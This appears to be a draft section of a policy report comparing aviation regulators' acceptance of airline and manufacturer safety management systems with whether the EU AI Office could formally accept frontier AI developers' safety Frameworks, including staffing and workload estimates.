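In early 2018 someone complained to the US Department of Transportation's hotline about the FAA's oversight of Southwest Airlines, whose SMS the FAA accepted under the 2015 rule. That April, an engine failure on a Southwest flight killed a passenger. The department's Office of Inspector General then spent about 18 months examining how the FAA supervised the airline, reading the FAA's rules and guidance and interviewing FAA officials, airline staff and unions. It published the results in *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines’ Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020).

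Senior FAA managers told the auditors that the local office was not prepared to oversee Southwest's SMS when the agency accepted it. The FAA had rushed the implementation and its own training to meet regulatory deadlines. Nearly two years after the last deadline, it still had no guidance on how inspectors should evaluate an airline's risk assessments. Inspectors could confirm that Southwest had a procedure for assessing risks, but they had no agreed way to judge the quality of the assessments.

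The auditors' main example resembles the turboprop airline's problem with its holds. Southwest's workers counted bags by hand and recorded where they loaded them, and a gate agent typed in the figures for the pilots. In January 2018 the FAA learned that these figures were often wrong. Southwest made more than 4,000 errors of at least 300 pounds between March 2018 and July 2019. Seven to 24 errors a month exceeded 1,500 pounds, and the largest was nearly 7,000 pounds.

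Southwest submitted an analysis concluding that errors below 1,500 pounds did not affect safety. The FAA didn't accept this as a definition of "accurate", but it used the figure as its threshold for reporting. It also let the airline keep flying with larger errors, because Southwest had assessed the risk as low. The FAA's principal inspector did not believe Southwest had found the true cause, yet the agency granted several extensions and closed its investigation without enforcement action.

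Southwest's SMS made oversight worse. The FAA treated a risk assessment from the system as a reason not to enforce a rule, although the FAA's own regulations say that an SMS is no substitute for compliance. ICAO reserves the freedom to resolve problems internally for firms whose results satisfy the authority, but the FAA gave Southwest that freedom without good grounds for being satisfied.

In other cases the inspectors didn't look at the risk assessment at all. They approved major changes to Southwest's pilot training in recovery from stalls and bounced landings without asking whether the airline had assessed the changes. Southwest hadn't assessed them, though the rules required it to. In February 2019 a Southwest aircraft with 146 passengers damaged both wings on the runway while trying to land in gusting winds in Connecticut. The FAA recommended that the airline consider including gusts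 in its wind limits. It didn't know that Southwest had assessed the factors behind the incident and decided they were not hazards.

The DOT Office of Inspector General also reports that 28 of the 46 oversight staff it interviewed had concerns about Southwest's safety culture. One of them said that what the airline put on paper "never seems to get done the way they wrote it". Southwest told Fox News that it "adamantly" disagreed with these "unsubstantiated references". The interviews are weaker evidence than the baggage figures, because they record the opinions of officials whose office had strained relations with people inside and outside the FAA. The agency had replaced the office's leadership in June 2019, partly to repair those relations.

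The FAA accepted all 11 of the auditors' recommendations, including one to write the missing guidance on risk assessments, so the main findings are not seriously in dispute. But they concern one airline, which the auditors chose because of a complaint and a death. The audit also doesn't describe what the FAA examined before it accepted the SMS. The system may already have had faults that a better-prepared inspector would have seen, or it may have got worse after it was accepted.

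### Boeing's manuals and Boeing's workers

Boeing is a clearer case of an SMS that was well documented but little practised on the factory floor. In 2015 the company agreed to adopt an SMS as part of a settlement with the FAA over alleged quality and certification lapses. No regulation yet required manufacturers to have one, so the FAA treated Boeing's system as voluntary and accepted it in December 2020.

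Congress later had the FAA convene a panel of experts to review Boeing's safety management. Between March 2023 and February 2024 the panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, analysed seven staff surveys and interviewed more than 250 people from Boeing and the FAA. According to the panel's report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the agency's acceptance signified that Boeing's commercial aircraft business had implemented an SMS that met the intent of the American rules and of ICAO's Annex 19.

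The panel agreed that Boeing's procedures reflected both frameworks, so an official who read only the manuals would have found little to object to. But many employees knew little about the SMS or its purpose, and the manuals didn't explain what most employees were supposed to do. The documents also kept changing, and Boeing described the revision of its main SMS manual between 2022 and 2023 only as "Major Rewrite". Boeing counted how many employees had completed SMS training but didn't measure whether they had learned anything.

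More positively, the training had become more practical each year, and the FAA panel praised a scheme in which trained employees explained the SMS to their own work areas. However, the panel relied mainly on interviews and other qualitative evidence, and some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them first. Its task did not include investigating accidents, so its findings can't show that a better SMS would have prevented one. The FAA still agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, as it announced in *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

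The NTSB's accident investigators addressed that question more directly. On 5 January 2024, a panel filling an unused exit opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 shortly after take-off, slightly injuring eight people. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the accident to Boeing's factory in Renton, near Seattle. Workers there had removed four bolts to open the panel so that others could repair rivets. Nobody made the required record of the removal, so nothing prompted an inspection when someone closed the panel without the bolts.

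The FAA had accepted Boeing's SMS three years before the accident. The FAA adviser who had helped Boeing develop it told investigators that the agency accepted it because Boeing had set up the necessary processes and procedures and the FAA had seen the company carry them out. The system did not become operational until June 2021, six months after acceptance. It had not fully reached the 737 production line when the accident happened, and Boeing was aiming for 2025. The investigators interviewed 15 people who worked on or around the line, including front-line managers, and none could explain what an SMS was.

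Boeing's SMS had detected part of the problem. Boeing's instruction for removing parts was more than 50 pages long, and the company had substantively revised it 11 times in ten years. In June 2023, about three months before it built the aircraft, Boeing began a formal risk review of removals, which was still going on when the panel blew out. A working SMS is supposed to identify such a hazard and then control it, but Boeing's had only identified that removals were going wrong.

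The NTSB called the SMS an "immature program". It noted that the FAA had not formally overseen the system, which had not identified the risk that an aircraft might leave the factory with such a defect. The NTSB's press summary, *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, calls the system "inadequate", but "immature" fits better because the review was unfinished.

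The lack of oversight makes Boeing an imperfect test of acceptance. In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors carried out 76 audits at Renton, but none of the inspectors interviewed had audited the SMS. They had received no training in overseeing one, and the agency had no guidance on how to supervise a voluntary programme. The case shows what can happen when an authority accepts a system and then doesn't inspect it, but not how acceptance would have worked if regular inspections had followed.

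### Canada's phased introduction

Transport Canada, which regulates Canadian aviation, was the first authority to require aviation companies to have an SMS. After pilot projects with airlines and small operators, it decided that companies would need to build their systems in phases. The rule took effect on 31 May 2005. Companies that applied for a certificate on or after that date had to have an SMS in place at once, but the 74 airlines and associated maintenance companies already in business had an exemption until September 2008. The EU and the FAA later made a similar distinction between new and existing companies.

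The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Oversight of Air Transportation Safety* (2008) examined how the department was managing this change. It found that the department had developed procedures for validating companies' systems, that staff were following them, and that the department was trying to keep the validations consistent. These findings are more favourable than any the American auditors made about Southwest, and they suggest that an authority can at least run an orderly acceptance process.

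The auditors were less satisfied with how Transport Canada was managing the move to SMS oversight. It had moved staff from traditional inspections to SMS work without measuring how many fewer inspections it was doing as a result. It had not worked out how many inspectors it needed or what skills they should have. It also lacked short- and medium-term measures it could use to spot problems. The auditors did not examine the level of safety, so their report can't show whether the companies with validated systems were flying more safely.

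In an example of the new approach from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, an inspector assesses whether a company has a system to make sure that its aircraft's tyres are properly inflated, and follows up if necessary, instead of checking the tyres directly. One good assessment can cover every tyre in the fleet, including those the inspector would never have looked at. But no official is checking the tyres if a poor assessment has replaced the old inspection.

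*Auditor General of Canada Identifies TCCA Safety Oversight Weaknesses* (Avionics News, 2012), a trade magazine's account of a second audit, reports that Canada's rules were consistent with international standards but that the auditors told Transport Canada to improve key aspects of its surveillance. The auditor general, Michael Ferguson, said the department had to be diligent in overseeing companies' safety systems.

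The transport minister promised to carry out the auditors' recommendations by the end of 2013. Transport Canada (2012) also pointed out that accidents had fallen over the previous ten years while air traffic grew. We can't infer much about SMS from that decline, because the ten years began before the SMS rule and the total included many operators that weren't yet required to have a system. In Transport Canada's *Follow-up Audit of Civil Aviation* (2016), the department's auditors checked whether it had carried out the recommendations of 2008 and 2012.

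In its *Watchlist 2012*, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, which investigates accidents, also warned that several recent investigations had shown operators struggling to move from traditional safety management to an SMS.

Suppose the turboprop airline were Canadian and had set up a reporting system to satisfy the new rule. If its managers kept reprimanding whoever was on shift when bags were put in the wrong hold, the loaders would soon stop reporting mix-ups. An inspector would then find a sound procedure in the manual and an almost empty file of reports. The lack of reports could mean either that the bags were being loaded correctly or that the loaders were afraid to report mistakes.

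### What a closer examination can catch

The case for prior acceptance would be stronger if its supporters could show how many applicants authorities had sent back and why, but no counts seem to have been published. The closest evidence is from the FAA's voluntary programme for manufacturers, where the agency had accepted only five of 30 participants' systems by October 2023. This suggests that acceptance was more than a formality, but most of the other 25 may not have finished.

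The better evidence concerns airworthiness certificates, a different kind of approval from acceptance of a safety management system. Between 2014 and 2018 Southwest bought 88 used aircraft, mostly from foreign airlines, and each needed a certificate before it could carry passengers in the United States. Private representatives authorised to act for the FAA issued the approvals. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that they had approved 71 of the 88 aircraft, each on the day a repair station inspected it. The whole process normally takes three to four weeks. The representatives told the auditors that they had relied on Southwest's summaries to meet the airline's timetable.

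When Southwest later went through the records properly, it found 360 previously unknown major repairs. By October 2019 it had physically inspected 39 of the aircraft, and 24 of them had repairs that were undocumented, did not meet the standards or could not be verified. Those 24 aircraft had made more than 150,000 flights.

All 88 aircraft had been approved in advance, but many of the faults could have been found on the day of the approval by anyone who opened the maintenance records or looked closely at the fuselage. The FAA came to the same conclusion, and in April 2018 it stopped Southwest from conducting these inspections alone and began taking part in the checks on every aircraft. A check before use can stop real defects if the person responsible does the work, but a rushed one may be worse than none because everyone afterwards assumes that somebody looked.

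An aircraft is easier to check than a management system, because an inspector can compare a repair with a drawing. Still, some of the faults in the SMS cases would have been just as easy to find. An inspector who asked for the risk assessment for Southwest's new pilot training would have discovered that there wasn't one. At Boeing, an inspector who spent a morning talking to workers on the 737 line would have learned that the SMS had not reached them.

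When the FAA accepted Boeing's SMS, though, the company had not yet put it into operation, so it would have been unsurprising if workers had never heard of it. Their ignorance was alarming only three years later. To detect it, the FAA would have had to delay acceptance or assess the system again. European inspectors have the same difficulty with the upper levels of their four-level scale. Repeated ratings of the same firms on that scale could show whether systems improve after acceptance, and how quickly, but no authority seems to have published such ratings.

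### Whether the systems prevent accidents

Even a perfect acceptance process would be of little use if an SMS didn't improve safety. According to the FAA panel, when the FAA asked manufacturers about this in 2009, Boeing replied that it expected only small benefits to its own safety and compliance. The FAA describes SMS as an effective approach with real safety benefits. Neither statement is a measurement, and Boeing was also arguing that firms should adopt these systems voluntarily rather than under a new regulation.

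The audits and investigations of Southwest, Boeing and Canada don't settle the question, because none of them compares accidents at firms with an SMS to those at firms without one.

They also don't compare firms whose systems an authority had accepted beforehand with firms whose systems it had not, so they can't show that acceptance adds anything. Until it is clear which parts of an SMS matter most, an inspector can't be sure which gaps should prevent acceptance.

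The FAA's own figures have the same limitation. To support its 2024 rule, the agency reviewed 215 accidents from 2015 to 2019 and judged that an SMS could have mitigated 35 serious ones involving charter and commuter operators. That judgement depends on hindsight, because once an investigator has explained an accident, it is easy to imagine a safety manager spotting the hazard. Boeing had identified a very similar hazard through its SMS, but the bolts still went missing. "Could have mitigated" is also a weaker claim than "would have prevented". The FAA still let existing charter operators declare their own compliance, so it evidently did not think the accidents showed a need for prior acceptance.

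The 2024 rule may eventually produce better evidence, because it treats new and existing charter companies differently. After May 2027 the FAA could compare findings from the first routine inspections of new companies, whose SMS it assessed beforehand, with those of existing companies, which only sent in a declaration. The comparison would need care, because new companies have less experience and existing ones have more settled habits, good and bad.

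It would take much longer to tell from accident numbers whether examining every SMS beforehand prevents accidents. The FAA's 35 accidents amount to seven a year, in an industry that now has almost 1,850 charter companies. If the examinations prevented a quarter of those accidents, the yearly total would fall by less than two, which would be hard to distinguish from chance.

### Acceptance as a threshold

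Defenders of acceptance can fairly reply to most of this that they never claimed it proves a system works. A firm gains acceptance by showing that it has the necessary parts and people, and the authority then uses surveillance to check how the system performs. On this view, acceptance is not to blame for what happened at Southwest or Boeing.

The cases partly support this reply. The baggage errors continued for nearly two years because of what FAA officials did after they knew about them. At Boeing, nobody inspected the SMS after acceptance, and in 2012 the auditors in Canada called for better surveillance. None of these failures shows that examining the systems was a mistake.

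But the reply depends on surveillance following acceptance and on inspectors knowing what to look for, and in all three cases at least one of these was missing or weak. The threshold can also make later judgement harder. When Southwest wanted to start flying to Hawaii, FAA managers said they couldn't take their concerns about its safety culture into account because the airline otherwise met the technical requirements. If an authority defines the threshold by what it can easily check, it may have no agreed grounds for acting on anything else.

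The same staff also do both kinds of checking. The FAA rushed its inspectors' training to meet the deadlines for acceptance, and Canada took staff from inspections to work on the new systems. An initial test can be useful even when later checks are rare if the examiner sees the candidate perform, as in a driving test. But an authority that accepts an SMS before the firm has used it has mostly seen a description of how the system will work. If the authority can't do both jobs well, the American and Canadian cases suggest keeping the first examination short and putting the better inspectors on the later ones.

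## Is there a standard against which an AI framework could be accepted?

Even a short first examination requires a standard. An inspector who rejects an airline's safety management system (SMS) can point to the rule it fails. If two officials at the AI Office disagreed about a Framework, they would need a shared text to settle the matter. Otherwise, the outcome would depend on which of them reviewed it.

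Aviation authorities judge safety management systems without an agreed figure for how much risk is too much. The lack of an agreed figure for AI models therefore does not by itself show that AI lacks a standard for accepting frameworks.

### Process rules and the rules beneath them

Part 5 of the American rules requires an operator to define a process for determining whether a risk is acceptable, but it doesn't specify the acceptable level. ICAO's manual includes a matrix of probability and severity as an example for firms to adapt. The turboprop airline might rate a baggage mix-up as more serious than a rival does, and both could still have an acceptable SMS if each had a sensible method and acted on the results.

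Aviation does use numerical limits for aircraft design. Under the certification guidance for large aeroplanes, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. A designer has to meet that limit to get a type certificate, but an airline doesn't have to meet any such limit to have its SMS accepted. The lack of agreed limits in AI is therefore a bigger obstacle to approving models than to accepting Frameworks.

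Process rules are enough for an SMS partly because other rules set the substantive requirements. An airline can't use its SMS to decide how long its pilots may fly without rest, or how far back the aircraft's centre of gravity may lie. When Southwest's baggage figures were wrong, the FAA could have enforced a separate requirement for accurate weights, whatever the airline's risk assessment concluded.

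A Framework is backed by far fewer external rules than an airline's safety management system. The Code lists some security measures, though a developer may replace them with others that achieve the same objectives. Neither the Code nor the AI Act sets the capabilities at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. The developer has to set these limits in its Framework, along with the procedure for applying them. If an authority checked only the procedure, as it largely can with an airline, it would not examine the limits.

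### What the Code requires in a Framework

Measure 1.1 of the Code starts with a general duty to describe, at a high level, the processes and measures that the developer uses or plans to use against systemic risk. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has written a template for Frameworks and takes this duty to cover everything from identifying risks to securing the model against theft. The measure then lists more specific contents:

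1. **Trigger points.** The developer describes and justifies the points at which it will run quick tests. It can define them by time, training computation, stage of development or who has access to the model.
2. **Risk tiers and acceptance criteria.** For each systemic risk, the developer defines tiers in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The developer may use other criteria if tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the four risks that every developer must consider.
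3. **Mitigations.** The developer describes in broad terms the safeguards it would need at each tier.
4. **Timelines.** The developer's estimate of when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, with the assumptions behind it.
5. **Outside input.** It states whether and how outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead. Independent evaluations of the model don't count here.
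6. **Responsibilities.** It describes who is responsible for assessing and mitigating risk.
7. **Updates.** It describes how it will revise the Framework and confirm a new version.

This is already a usable standard for completeness, because an official can check whether each item is in the document. It is harder to judge whether each item is adequate, because the Code's wording on this is general. Tiers must be "appropriate", and the developer must justify how its use of them keeps risk acceptable. If a developer promised to act once its model became "dangerous", it would have a tier, but that tier would be hardly measurable. The Code also requires the whole Framework to be "state-of-the-art", so an official would have to know what other developers are doing.

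### Google DeepMind's framework against the list

Google has signed the Code, and its AI laboratory publishes a framework that others can compare with the list. The table uses version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April.

| Required item | What the published document contains | What an official would still have to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger points | Checks for changes in capability after post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour; a fuller assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment | Whether these checks come early enough to catch a danger during training or internal tests |
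| Risk tiers | "Critical" capability levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, manipulation, and AI research and misalignment; lower "tracked" levels for some of these | Whether the levels are measurable and low enough |
| Acceptance criteria | Conditions under which the remaining risk counts as acceptable once a model reaches a level | Whether the conditions are firm enough to stop a launch |
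| Mitigations | Recommended levels of security, and a process for choosing and reviewing other safeguards | Whether a process will do where the Code calls for a description of the safeguards |
| Timelines | Alert thresholds meant to give warning of a critical level; no dates in the account of risk management | Whether the Office's copy has dates, and how well Google has justified them |
| Outside input | A statement that Google DeepMind may involve outsiders, including governments | Whether this amounts to a process |
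| Responsibilities | A section on governance structure | Whether the people responsible have enough authority and time |
| Updates | A promise of periodic review, a section on updates and a record of past changes | Whether the reviews are frequent enough and who can confirm a new version |

The entry on outside input is the easiest to fault. Google DeepMind writes that "where appropriate, we may engage relevant external actors, including governments", which describes no process and leaves open whether outsiders influence its decisions. An official could send that sentence back without having any opinion about AI risk, much as an inspector could return an operations manual that has no procedure for reporting hazards.

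It is easier to confirm that a framework contains acceptance criteria than to judge them. When Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider which models are already public. It reasons that if another developer's model is similarly capable and has few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. This reasoning has some merit, since an attacker could use the other model instead. But if an authority accepted this criterion, the limit would loosen whenever a competitor released a poorly protected model, and two developers with the same criterion could each cite the other's model to justify releasing their own.

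Google DeepMind may also respond to a model reaching an alert threshold by changing the threshold, provided it considers the risks acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. This can be reasonable, because a test may turn out to be easier than causing the harm it was meant to detect. But an official would want to see the evidence for each change, and the framework wouldn't provide it.

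CSET considers it critical that developers must define their risk tiers in advance, but the Google DeepMind document suggests that this safeguard depends on how tightly a developer words its criteria. A model can meet the security condition if it has the recommended level of protection or if the company "otherwise" finds its protection adequate. The company acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science is still developing.

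These criticisms apply to the public text, and the AI Office may hold a fuller one. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the publicly available summary of its Framework under the Code. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document in May, it added that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic has likewise published a compliance framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. An authority would therefore have to decide which document it was accepting. Otherwise, a developer could make firm promises in one document and change its practice under another.

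### Scores for twelve published frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to grade these documents. It scores the frameworks of twelve developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 50% for a moderately detailed treatment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one.

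Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A developer that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best commitment on every criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
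| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The researchers chose a deliberately aspirational benchmark, and although their criteria resemble parts of the Code, they didn't design them to test compliance with it. These figures therefore don't mean that the frameworks are 18% safe, or that a typical one meets 18% of the Code. The researchers also scored whether a framework described the required processes, not how good those processes were, so a developer could score well for having capability thresholds even if it set them far too high. Even this long exercise was mostly a check of completeness, with marks for detail and firm wording.

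SaferAI, one of the groups that have pressed the Commission to use its powers firmly, chose the criteria, weighted them and applied them. All six researchers did the work there, and they adapted the criteria from an earlier paper by Siméon Campos, one of the six, and others. They disclose that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati firm that came third. None of this makes the scores wrong, and the researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores so that readers could check it.

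It is harder to tell whether other people would give the same scores. One researcher scored three parts of each framework and another scored governance. Two more reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. That should have made the scoring more consistent, but it doesn't show how often two people scoring the same document separately would agree. An authority would need to know that before relying on scores like these, because a developer refused by one official would ask whether another would have accepted its framework.

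The ranking also depends on the weights. The researchers weighted the four parts equally. Leaving out governance and averaging the other three puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic and moves G42 from third to fifth. Rankings by other organisations differ too. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The researchers explain that the two projects measured different things, because AI Lab Watch looked at developers' wider safety work as well as their frameworks.

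An official could still use some of the findings. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Almost none had a way to look for kinds of risk that nobody had listed yet. Several measured risk relative to competitors, as Google DeepMind does. An official who found these gaps in a Framework could name them in a letter and expect the developer to understand what was missing.

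An authority couldn't set a pass mark from the scores alone. None of the twelve would have passed at 50%, and nine would have passed at 15%. The study also covers documents that have since changed, such as Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which was replaced in February 2026.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve published policies under shared headings, such as the capabilities at which a model would pose severe risk and require new safeguards, but doesn't score them. The shared headings suggest that an official could check a framework for completeness, but they don't help the official decide between two developers that have set different thresholds for the same danger.

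### Where a standard is closest

Governance had the highest combined score in the SaferAI study, at 75%, although most developers did poorly on it. The researchers suggest that developers can borrow governance practices from other industries but may still have to invent methods of analysing AI risk. An aviation inspector would know how to check for internal audit and for an executive in charge of risk. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having such an executive was also zero.

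The European Commission has since published something close to an inspector's checklist for this part of a framework. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), dated 28 October, interprets the Code's rules on who manages systemic risk. The Code divides the work into risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report compares this division with practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities for developers and a detailed checklist. These are recommendations, but an official could use them to find, for example, that a developer had nobody independent to provide assurance.

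An authority could therefore begin by accepting the governance part of a Framework without giving an opinion on the risk tiers. It would have to make that limit very clear, because outsiders might otherwise think it had accepted the whole document and judged the developer's tiers to be safe.

### A moving state of the art

The main argument against a fixed standard is that it would soon be out of date. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework, in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The latest introduced the lower "tracked" levels, and an official using a standard written in 2025 wouldn't have known to look for them. A standard that prescribed particular tests could also keep developers from changing their practices, as approval might.

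A completeness check avoids most of this difficulty, because a developer can change its tests without changing the list of things a Framework must contain. Measure 1.1 would have been as easy to apply to Google DeepMind's September 2025 version as to the latest one. But a developer can satisfy such a check with very little thought. METR's template, which follows the Code's list item by item, is useful to a firm writing its first Framework, but it would be just as useful to one that only wanted to look complete. ICAO had the same concern about safety management systems and phased them in to discourage box-ticking.

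Another option is to let acceptance expire. The AI Office could tie renewal to signatories' yearly review, though this would depart from the aviation model, since European airlines' certificates have no expiry date. If signatories had to submit that review when applying for renewal, the Office would see their records of lapses without having to ask.

A 12-month limit wouldn't be enough by itself. Google DeepMind's versions came roughly seven to nine months apart, so each new version would have replaced the accepted one before the acceptance expired. The Office would also have to decide which changes ended an acceptance early, and Stelling and colleagues describe one that probably should. xAI's final framework of August 2025 omitted the specific capability thresholds that had appeared in a draft. By then xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. If an authority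 had accepted the draft, xAI would have had to explain the deletion before relying on the new version.

The phrase "state of the art" could serve as a moving standard. An official could take the best commitment any developer had made on each item and require the others to match it or explain why not. This test would keep up with practice without changes to the rules, and a developer would struggle to claim that a measure was impractical when a competitor had adopted it. However, if all developers are weak on something, the state of the art is weak too. The best commitments in the SaferAI study scored only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation. Developers might also become reluctant to promise anything that their competitors would then have to match, or they might welcome the chance to burden those competitors.

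Martino Lena suggests a step between checking completeness and ruling on adequacy. She argues that the AI Office has to enforce the law using definitions that developers partly write themselves and that are hard to compare. She proposes a public taxonomy of the choices involved in safety work, which would make those choices visible without dictating them. Developers might have to disclose, in the same terms, why they stopped testing for a particular danger. Officials could then more easily notice that one developer had stopped much earlier than the rest, although they would still need a reason to call that unacceptable.

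Vague commitments make a framework harder to enforce even where nobody accepts it in advance. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. If a developer has promised only to "consider" a pause, it is hard to show that it broke its promise. An official who read the framework beforehand could at least ask for a more definite commitment.

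### What the standards bodies are writing

A formal European standard would give officials a firmer basis than the Code. Work on standards for the AI Act is well under way, but mostly for a different group of firms. BSI, the British standards body, says its planned overview of the work is for providers of high-risk AI systems, which include those the Act regulates because of their use. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk come under separate rules.

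CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, have struggled to finish even those standards on time. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026, including asking a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. On 12 July 2026 they adopted EN 18286, a standard on quality management, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that after adoption, the Commission reviews whether to publish a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Compliance with a standard listed there can bring a presumption of conformity.

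A quality management standard is the closest of these to aviation's SMS rules, since both concern how a firm organises its work. The AI Office could use one as a template for the parts of a Framework on responsibilities, audits and updates. Developers can already seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in 2023. The Code allows signatories to rely on international standards to the extent that those standards cover its provisions. But a general management standard doesn't specify how capable a model must be at, for example, designing a pathogen before its developer has to add a safeguard.

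MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is delaying the launch of technical standards for general-purpose models so that it can test the Code first. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu puts the expected date at August 2027 or later. The delay makes some sense if the Commission uses the time to learn from the Frameworks it has received, because standards written before anyone had compared those Frameworks might just copy what the largest developers already do. Until the standards arrive, the Code is the only detailed text against which the Office could accept a Framework.

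Governments are also working on the tests that a standard would need. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes an international network for AI measurement and evaluation whose members include the EU, the UK, the United States, Japan and Kenya. Christoph wants developers' documents and test results to be specified clearly enough for a regulator in one country to interpret an evaluation done in another. That could spare developers the conflicting interpretations that aviation firms with approvals from several States face. The AI Office has held a workshop on who should do the testing, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents its report on the qualifications and independence evaluators need. If evaluators agreed on how to run a test, officials could compare two developers' results, but someone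 would still have to decide how bad a result must be to stop a model.

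## Time, staff and responsibility: what a formal decision would cost and change

If the AI Office had to accept or reject Frameworks, its officials would have to read each one closely enough to defend the decision in court. The FAA's 2024 rule extended safety management system requirements to about 2,550 charter and air-tour operators, far too many to examine quickly. The AI Office would have far fewer Frameworks to examine, since only about ten developers make the most advanced models, but it has very few people to examine them.

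[To check before publication: the articles of EU law, the court cases and the 2025 fine against Boeing come from the author's own knowledge. Pour Demain's recommendation comes from Christoph's summary and not from the original. Official figures on FAA certification delays are still missing.]

### How many people the AI Office has

Sources differ slightly on how many people work in the unit that supervises the most advanced models. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* gives 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that draws on Politico, gives 37. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, out of more than 140 in the whole Office.

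The Office has grown since December 2024, when it had about 85 staff, some 30 of them working on implementing the AI Act (Voss, 2024, *Getting serious about AI rules*). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted more than 200 people on implementation within a year. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit had 71 people between them in summer 2026, and that the Commission expected about 40 more posts across the two during 2027.

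The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, Christoph writes. Eight think tanks asked for the same number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The safety and compliance units both work on general-purpose models, so it may be fairer to compare the 160 with their combined staff of 71 than with the safety unit's 36, as commentators often do. If the Commission filled all the new posts, the two units would have about 111 people by the end of 2027.

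Filling the posts may be hard. Dagens PS' *EU blir världens AI-polis* attributes slow recruitment largely to the EU's rigid pay scales, which compete badly with salaries at AI firms. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. The Office also competes with other governments for staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts the Office's budget at €46.5 million, less than half of the UK AI Security Institute's initial £100 million, and reports that at least two people left the Office for the institute that year.

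A duty to decide would make the shortage of specialists worse. An official who rejects a Framework because its test for dangerous biological knowledge is inadequate has to defend that judgment against the researchers who designed the test, which takes expertise that filing the Framework does not. The EU's recent amendments to the AI Act give the Office more work, including sole supervision of AI products whose makers also built the underlying model.

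### Once a year for each developer, or once for each model

Frontier developers now often release models within weeks of one another, but one Framework covers all of a developer's models. The workload therefore depends mostly on what the Office would have to decide. A rough estimate needs some assumptions:

- There are ten developers, about the number that received the Office's safety questions in August, and each releases six new models a year.
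- An official has 200 working days a year for this work.
- A first decision on a Framework takes six officials four weeks, including interviews at the firm and legal review. A yearly renewal takes half as much work.
- A decision on a model takes four officials three weeks if they rely on the developer's Model Report, and twice as much work if they also run their own tests.

| What the Office decides | Decisions a year | Working days for each | Full-time officials needed | Share of a 36-person unit |
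| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every Framework, for the first time | 10 | 120 | 6 | 17% |
| Every Framework, at yearly renewal | 10 | 60 | 3 | 8% |
| Every new model, from documents | 60 | 60 | 18 | 50% |
| Every new model, with the Office's own tests | 60 | 120 | 36 | 100% |

The times are guesses, since no authority has done this work yet. The Office could probably manage the Frameworks even if the guesses were far too low. If a first decision took twice as long as guessed, the unit would spend a third of its year on Frameworks, and much less afterwards. If decisions on models took twice as long, the Office would need its whole unit just to read Model Reports, or 72 people if it also tested the models.

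Approving changes would require slightly more staff. If each developer made two important changes to its Framework a year and each change took 15 working days to review, the Office would need one and a half more officials. It could need many more if the rule also covered minor changes, because developers would submit every change to be safe.

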